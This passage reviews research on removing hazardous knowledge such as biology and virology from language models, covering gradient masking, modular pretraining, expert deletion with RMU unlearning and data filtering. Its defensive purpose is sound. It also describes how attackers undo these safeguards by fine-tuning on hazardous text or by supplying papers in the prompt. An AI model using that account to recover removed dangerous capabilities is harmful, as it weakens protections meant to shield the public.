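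The original method blocks gradients as they flow back through chosen activations. This also disturbs the updates to earlier layers and lets the target text change some of the weights that the developer means to keep. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025), a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, describes selective gradient masking, which calculates all the gradients normally and then discards the ones for the weights the developer wants to keep. The paper compares the two methods by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. Masking removed more Spanish and did less harm to English, however much of the Spanish was unlabelled.

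They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and confined biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. After they deleted those parts, an attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to bring the model back to the level of one trained on all the data. That is roughly two thirds of the number of tokens labelled as biology in the original training data, which was about 137 million. The method required about 5% to 6% more computation to reach a given level of general knowledge.

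The main advantage over filtering is lower leakage. No classifier finds every document on a subject, and a filtered model learns from whatever gets through. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to know as much as the model did after the deletion. In one test, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was

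965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

In the largest bilingual model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled. Smaller models leaked more. With filtering, leakage by this measure is always 100%.

Leakage is low because, once the removable weights have learned some Spanish from labelled examples, Spanish text that the classifier missed mainly changes those same weights. This probably works better for Spanish and English, which share few words, than it would for virology and the rest of biology.

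*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Each restricted subject had its own small MLP in every layer. One 800-million-parameter model had four of these modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A single training run produced a model that worked with any combination of modules switched on. Producing models for just five of these combinations by filtering would have taken five times as much computation.

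They measured what remained after a deletion by calculating how far through its training an ordinary model would have reached the same loss on the deleted subject. When only half the data had labels, the figure was 60% for their method and 85% for filtering. The 60% partly reflects general knowledge of English and science, which is much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper. When all the data had labels, the two methods performed about equally.

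Roland and colleagues tested a small attack that used about half a million tokens for each subject. The modular models resisted it about as well as filtered ones, but the researchers expect an attacker with much more data to recover part of the capability from either kind.

### Moving a capability out of a finished model

Gradient routing requires the developer to pre-train a new model, which is expensive. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge out of existing mixture-of-experts models with 26 to 35 billion parameters. Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to every layer. It trains the new experts on hazardous text and the old ones on ordinary text, and trains the router to send hazardous topics to the new experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies RMU to the remaining model. RMU is an unlearning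 method that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction.

The table shows scores on WMDP-Bio, the test of hazardous biology described earlier, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Original | New experts deleted | Deleted and cleaned up | After further ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% |
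| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% |

Deleting the new experts left each model with 65% to 84% of its advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge had stayed in the old weights. The clean-up removed nearly all of the remaining advantage, but fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life-science material taken out, restored much of it. A deliberate attacker would fine-tune on hazardous text instead and would probably recover more.

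Jin and colleagues emphasise a better result, in which Qwen3.5 scored only 42.8% after the same fine-tuning. In that test, they fine-tuned the model with the new experts attached, then deleted those experts, which had absorbed much of the returning knowledge. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the model never receives the extra experts, so the last column of the table is a better guide to what happens when they fine-tune it. REX still helped in that case, because models that had only the clean-up scored between 71% and 81%.

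*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to move knowledge by keeping it separate from the start. Each data owner trains an expert on its own closed data, and the developer combines these experts with one trained on public data, without training them together. If the developer leaves out an expert, the model can keep only the part of that expert's knowledge that the public data also taught, because the other experts never trained on its data.

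In FlexOlmo, which is designed to respect data owners' permissions, adding the closed experts improved average performance by 41% over the public expert alone. This figure doesn't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to replace those experts. Separating the experts protects the data better than it protects the capability, because an attacker with similar data could fine-tune the public expert like any other model.

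### Never teaching the capability

Researchers measure these methods against filtering the training data, because knowledge a model never learned can't be extracted from it. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, or 8% to 9% of all documents. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers.

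Other studies report that very different amounts of training are needed to relearn a removed subject. The table shows how many tokens of text on that subject an attacker needed to restore a model to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Study | Text used to measure success | Filtering | RMU | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Wikipedia articles on biology | 85 to 92 million | 13 million | 92 million |
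| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical papers from PubMed | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

The second row comes from *DETER*, in which Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model of about a billion parameters. The attacker undid the filtering with 100,000 tokens, about as much text as one novel. That figure reflects two protections, because they also applied RMU to the filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 3,000 times as much text.

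The difference probably comes mostly from what each study counted as success. A novel's worth of papers is too little text to teach a model medicine. But Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so it wasn't especially good at predicting medical papers either, and a filtered model could catch up partly by learning what such papers look like. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model was much harder to match because it had trained on the same kind of articles used in the test. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about specific facts.

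The results also depend on how well the attacker tuned the attack. Glarou and Jaggi used whichever learning rate and schedule broke each model with the fewest tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate throughout. TAR looked strong until other researchers adjusted the learning-rate schedule, so a better-tuned attack might also reduce the amount of training needed to relearn filtered knowledge. For now, these amounts can be used to compare methods within a study but not across studies.

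Glarou and Jaggi added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 steps of ordinary pre-training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. Relearning then took about three times as many tokens as with filtering alone in their smallest model, and 20 times as many in their largest. This was still only 0.01% of the number of tokens used in pre-training. They note that medicine is a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, which may behave differently in larger models.

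An attacker may not have to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and put each paper's abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, because they could still read and reason about information they had never learned. Circuit breaking, a form of further training that disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, prevented this on its own. But none of the tested models, including those with both filtering and circuit breaking, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

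Shilov and colleagues expect gradient masking to have the same weakness, and a Tiered Language Model running without its key probably has it too. All these methods limit what a model remembers, so they protect least against an attacker who already has the relevant documents and only needs help understanding them.
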